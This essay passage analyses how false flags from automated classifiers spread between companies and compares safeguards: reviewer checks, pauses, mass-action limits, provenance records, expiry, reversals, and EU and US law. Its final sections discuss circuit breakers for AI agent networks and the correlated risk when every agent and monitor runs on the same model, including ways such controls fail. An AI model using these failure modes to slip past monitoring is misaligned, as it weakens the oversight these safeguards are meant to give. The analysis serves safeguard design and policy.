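Review stops false positives only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

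Radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

Rating a scan is quite different from judging an account, so these percentages may not carry over. But if reviewers caught 20% of false flags, R in the example would fall from 1.6 to 1.28, and false positives could still spread widely. If they caught 46%, R would fall to about 0.9.

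Reviewers may also agree with the software because they are short of time. A reviewer who catches 75% of the false flags they check properly, but approves half of all flags without checking, stops only 37.5% of false flags, which leaves R at exactly 1.

The safety team for Kenwood High School rejected an alert that Omnilert's reviewers had confirmed, so people can overrule both a machine and the people who agreed with it. There are too few such cases to show how often this happens, and reporters are more likely to hear about the failures.

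A company could measure how often its reviewers defer to the classifier by adding files it knows are innocent to the queue and counting how many of those flags the reviewers confirm. A hundred test files would take about eight hours to review, less than 1% of the total review time. The tests would also give reviewers, who see mostly real flags, a reason to keep looking carefully.

### Pauses, narrow penalties and limits on mass action

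A pause reduces the harm each mistake does to the user, even if it doesn't change R. If five companies each ban an innocent person for 60 days before an appeal succeeds, the person loses 300 days of service in total. If each company instead pauses the account for two days while somebody checks, the total is 10 days.

Discord intended to pause uploads in this way, but a bug turned the pauses into bans. Even without a bug, a pause can end before anyone has reviewed the case. If the account then reopens automatically, offenders can return whenever reviewers fall behind. If it closes automatically, the user is banned without a review. It seems sensible to reopen accounts suspected of spam and keep those suspected of child abuse paused, but then the company has to employ enough reviewers to handle the child abuse cases.

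An offender could also use the pause to delete evidence or warn others. The company can preserve the evidence by keeping a copy of the data, but it can do little to stop the offender from warning others.

Confining a penalty to one service, as Google does for misuse of its AI tools, limits how much a user can lose from a single flag. It is less effective when services depend on each other, and it leaves an offender with access to the other services.

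A limit on mass actions makes the software stop and call a person before it takes an unusually large number of actions. For example, a service might normally ban 1,000 accounts an hour and require approval to ban more than 2,000 an hour. If a faulty update starts flagging 50,000 innocent accounts an hour and staff need half an hour to notice, the software would ban 25,000 accounts without the limit and 1,000 with it. The drawback is that if a real attack used 50,000 fake accounts an hour, about 24,000 would escape an immediate ban in the first half hour.

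The limit should also count the people who depend on an account, or a suspension like Railway's would not trigger it. Requiring approval for suspensions that affect so many people would add very little work, because few customers are that large.

Slow errors, such as Discord's bug, can stay below any practical limit. Offenders can also deliberately use up the limit with thousands of worthless accounts while their valuable ones keep operating.

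### Records, expiry dates and reversals

Recording where each flag came from helps recipients avoid counting the same flag twice. If half of the recipients who act in the example do so only because they mistake a copy for independent evidence, such a record would reduce the share that act from 20% to 10% and reduce R to 0.8.

The record has to stay intact at each hand-off. A screenshot like the one allegedly sent at Kenwood omits most of it. The record also has to name the model, or it won't show that two companies used the same classifier. Companies would have to agree on a common format. They would also be sending each other more details about what someone is accused of, which could cause further harm if the record leaked.

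Expiry dates on flags remove errors that nobody has noticed, as well as those whose correction got lost. They work only if the time is counted from when somebody last checked the evidence. If the count restarts whenever another company copies the flag, four companies could keep a one-year flag active for four years.

The time needed for renewal varies widely. Lantern's members shared 6,941 account details in 2025, and rechecking each one for a minute would take 116 hours. Doing the same for the 12.1 million fingerprints on NCMEC's list would take about 100 years of full-time work. It would also achieve less, because an email address or website may change hands, while a picture of abuse will still show abuse years later.

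When a company discovers an error, it should tell every recipient directly, because corrections passed along a chain often get lost. If each message has an 80% chance of getting through and messages fail independently, a recipient has a 99% chance of getting at least one of three.

To withdraw a mistaken flag, the company needs a list of everyone it sent the flag to. The recipients then need to reopen their own decisions, a step Lantern's published rules don't mention. Software that bans people automatically could also lift those bans automatically, unless the recipient has other evidence. But an offender who broke into the sender's system could withdraw thousands of correct flags, so mass reversals need a limit as well.

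The safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Help against a common failure | How it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before passing on | Number of false flags that spread | Yes, if reviewers have other evidence | Reviewers defer to the software | Staff time and delay |
| Reversible pause | Loss from each mistake | Yes | Nobody reviews the case in time | Interruptions and more time for offenders |
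| Penalty on one service | Services lost per flag | Some | Other services depend on that one | Offenders keep the rest |
| Limit on mass actions | Number of sudden mistakes | Yes | Slow errors stay below it | Large attacks last longer |
| Record of origin | Number of recipients that act | Only if it names the model | It gets lost in forwarding | A common format and privacy risks |
| Expiry date | Duration of the error | Little, if the same model flags the person again | Each copy restarts the clock | Repeated checks |
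| Reversal sent to all recipients | Duration of the error | Little, because the companies never exchanged a flag | Recipients keep their bans | A list of recipients and new reviews |

As the last row shows, two companies that bought the same faulty classifier don't know about each other's mistakes, and only their supplier could tell them both.

### Who makes the decision when one company scores and another acts

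Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

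This leaves a loophole when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she considered wrong.

SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case saw that, under this argument, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain any decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

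The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". This suggests that the bank seldom overrode a low score, but it doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since a low score can be a good reason to refuse a loan.

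The same reasoning could apply to a storage company whose flags lead other companies to close accounts almost automatically. The storage company would then owe the user an explanation and, in many cases, a human review, even though other companies closed the accounts. It is uncertain whether courts would extend a ruling on credit scores this far.

The protection also doesn't apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. A reviewer who approves everything shouldn't count, but a user would struggle to prove how long the reviewer spent on their file. The ruling also came more than five years after OQ complained to the data protection authority, and someone who has lost access to their email needs help much sooner than that.

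EU lawmakers are revising Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The EU's data protection regulators wanted the changes clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

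The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, restores the wording of a right but also appears to let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the same decision. That would make it easier for a platform to ban users without a prior review, although users could still ask for one afterwards.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

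### Who has to hear about a correction

Article 19 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring the reversals described above. A company that corrects, deletes or restricts personal data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the company must also name the recipients. The May draft of the Digital Omnibus doesn't change this article.

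With that list, an innocent user could find out which other bans came from the same flag. But Article 19 doesn't require recipients to lift their bans. The user can ask each recipient to correct its own data, and a recipient that does so has to inform anyone it shared the data with. If a recipient refuses, it won't pass the correction on. A company could also argue that a flag is accurate because it correctly records what the classifier found.

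The exception for disproportionate effort may reward companies for keeping poor records. A company that never recorded who downloaded a flag will find it much harder to notify every recipient, and can use that as an excuse not to. A separate EU directive covers police forces, so a company's duty to tell them about a correction doesn't determine what the police must then do with their own files.

The Commission proposed a change that could have weakened these rights indirectly. Data would have counted as personal only for a company that could reasonably identify the person behind it. A company that received only a fingerprint or username might then have argued that it held no personal data. White reports that the governments rejected the change.

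In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has more detailed rules for credit agencies. A lender that refuses a loan because of a credit report must tell the applicant which agency supplied it. If the applicant disputes an entry, the agency usually has 30 days to investigate, and must delete anything that it can't verify. The agency must also pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry. If that company finds a mistake, it must send the correction to every nationwide agency to which it supplied the entry.

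The act also makes most negative entries expire after seven years. An agency can restore a deleted entry only if the source certifies that the entry is accurate. A similar rule would help the Meta users whose bans returned after a successful appeal.

However, a credit agency doesn't automatically tell earlier recipients of a report about a correction. The consumer has to ask the agency to notify them, and can choose only those who received the report in the past six months, or two years if they used it for employment. A lender that receives the notice doesn't have to reconsider the loan. The act probably doesn't cover Lantern's signals, because it concerns reports used for purposes such as credit, insurance and jobs, and doesn't treat a company's account of its own dealings with a customer as a credit report.

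### Reasons, appeals and a second pair of eyes

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users other ways to contest a ban. Under Article 17, a hosting company that removes content or closes an account because of what the user posted must tell the user why, including which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how to appeal. Bulk spam is exempt, so companies don't have to write to thousands of fake accounts.

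A statement that "our software detected a violation" would meet few of these requirements. But Article 17 doesn't specifically require a company to say that the flag came from another company's list. It also fits bans on linked accounts poorly, because the user may have posted nothing wrong on the closed account.

Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free appeal for at least six months after the decision. If the appeal gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise appeals, and the platform can't decide them by software alone. This should rule out the instant automated rejections that some Meta users in other countries suspected.

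"Supervise" is a weak requirement, though, since one employee could supervise a program that handles thousands of appeals. Article 20 also covers only services that spread users' content to the public, and it exempts most small companies. It generally doesn't cover private cloud storage, so a European in Mark's position might receive an explanation under Article 17 but have no right to appeal under Article 20. Neither article requires a platform to tell other companies or the police when an appeal succeeds.

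The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising faces on camera. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. As with NCMEC's three reviews, the second check adds little if both people make the same mistake. It would help if neither knew what the other had decided.

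The two-person rule has an exception for police, border and asylum authorities where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match may be most serious when these authorities are the users. The rule wouldn't cover Kenwood's gun detector even in Europe, because that system detects objects and doesn't identify people.

The rule hasn't taken effect yet. A deal reached in May 2026 set a new timetable for high-risk systems, including those that use biometrics (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives their new date as 2 December 2027. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

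Requiring two reviewers for every flag in the earlier example would increase the review time from 915 hours to 1,830. A company could avoid most of the extra time by asking for a second opinion only when the first reviewer confirms the flag. If the first reviewer rejected 75% of the 9,990 false positives and confirmed all 990 correct flags, the second would have about 3,490 flags to check, which would take 291 hours.

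### Halts for networks of agents

People can't review every decision if AI agents make them fast enough. At one decision per second and five minutes per review, 300 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledge that a capable system might overwhelm its human checkers in this way. They propose automatic circuit breakers for markets in which agents buy and sell each other's work.

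Monitoring software would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources. The response would depend on how serious they were:

1. The system makes transactions more expensive or limits the number of requests for the agents or part of the market involved.
2. If that isn't enough, it can pause all non-essential activity by every agent.
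3. After a halt, it sends the anomaly for analysis. Full activity resumes once the analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Unlike a market-wide halt, the first step lets most agents keep working. The third improves on a fixed 15-minute pause because the restart depends on finding out what happened. But it could keep the network stopped if nobody can explain the anomaly.

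Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed to others. If the storage company halts the agent that recommended banning the swimming coach, another agent may already be writing the letter. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every delegated task, so that it can stop those tasks too. They also call for a safe way to resume work if the interruption proves unwarranted.

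The proposed record of origins would store each decision in a log where agents can add entries but can't change existing ones. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back to the decision that caused it. Mistaken decisions would also stay in the log, so a withdrawn flag would need a later entry that every reader sees before the original flag.

These breakers respond mainly to speed and volume. They might stop a program that closes 50,000 accounts, but a single false accusation passed through three agents would look like ordinary work. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a small charge on every message, which would discourage agents from forwarding flags to everyone but would discourage corrections just as much unless those were exempt.

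Under the proposal, the system would also rapidly block agents that breach trust, perhaps by revoking their identity, freezing their deposits and marking their whole history for investigation. If the monitoring software were wrong about an agent, one false positive would trigger all of these penalties, which could create the problem that this kind of halt is meant to contain. A reversible pause would be a better first response.

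### When every agent runs on the same model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, are more pessimistic about circuit breakers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they break down the expected harm from an agent much as a bank does the expected loss on a loan. They multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how much it can affect). They then examine what changes when many agents depend on one model.

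Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of misjudging a case. If their errors are independent, 50 or more will practically never be wrong at once. But if they all run on the same model, an update could introduce a fault that misleads every agent. If the chance of such a fault is 1%, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together, and adding another 10,000 agents doesn't reduce that chance. A monitor built on the same model may also miss the fault.

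Separating the agents into groups can limit contagion, but it can't remove this shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee add that contagion may still spread between groups if agents can persuade each other through a second channel. Similarly, people at Kenwood kept passing on the cancelled alert outside Omnilert's system.

Their most striking result concerns harm that nobody can undo. If such events occur at random at a constant rate $h$ per year, the chance of at least one within $T$ years is

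$$1 - e^{-hT}.$$

At a rate of 1% per year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is about 9.5%. A breaker that reacts after the event doesn't change this chance, however quickly it works. Halving the rate, for example by preventing agents from taking the most dangerous actions, reduces the ten-year chance to 4.9%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk.

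The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action before it happens. This is realistic for a payment that leaves within a millisecond, but much less so for a ban, which a company can nearly always hold until a person approves it. Using several models may also help less than the argument implies, since models from different developers share many errors.

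Both works are theoretical, and neither reports a field trial. Tomašev and colleagues describe safeguards for future large agent networks. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and say that fitting their model to real data is an open problem. The closest evidence comes from simulations, such as the one in which fast controls and a loss limit kept trading agents from crashing a market.

For flags, the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions may be the most useful part of the argument. A company can restore an account after a mistaken ban, but it can't return photographs it has deleted. In its notice to Noah Dunnagan, Google said it would not consider deletion until almost eleven months after the suspension. Keeping the data that long uses some storage space but leaves time to correct a mistake.
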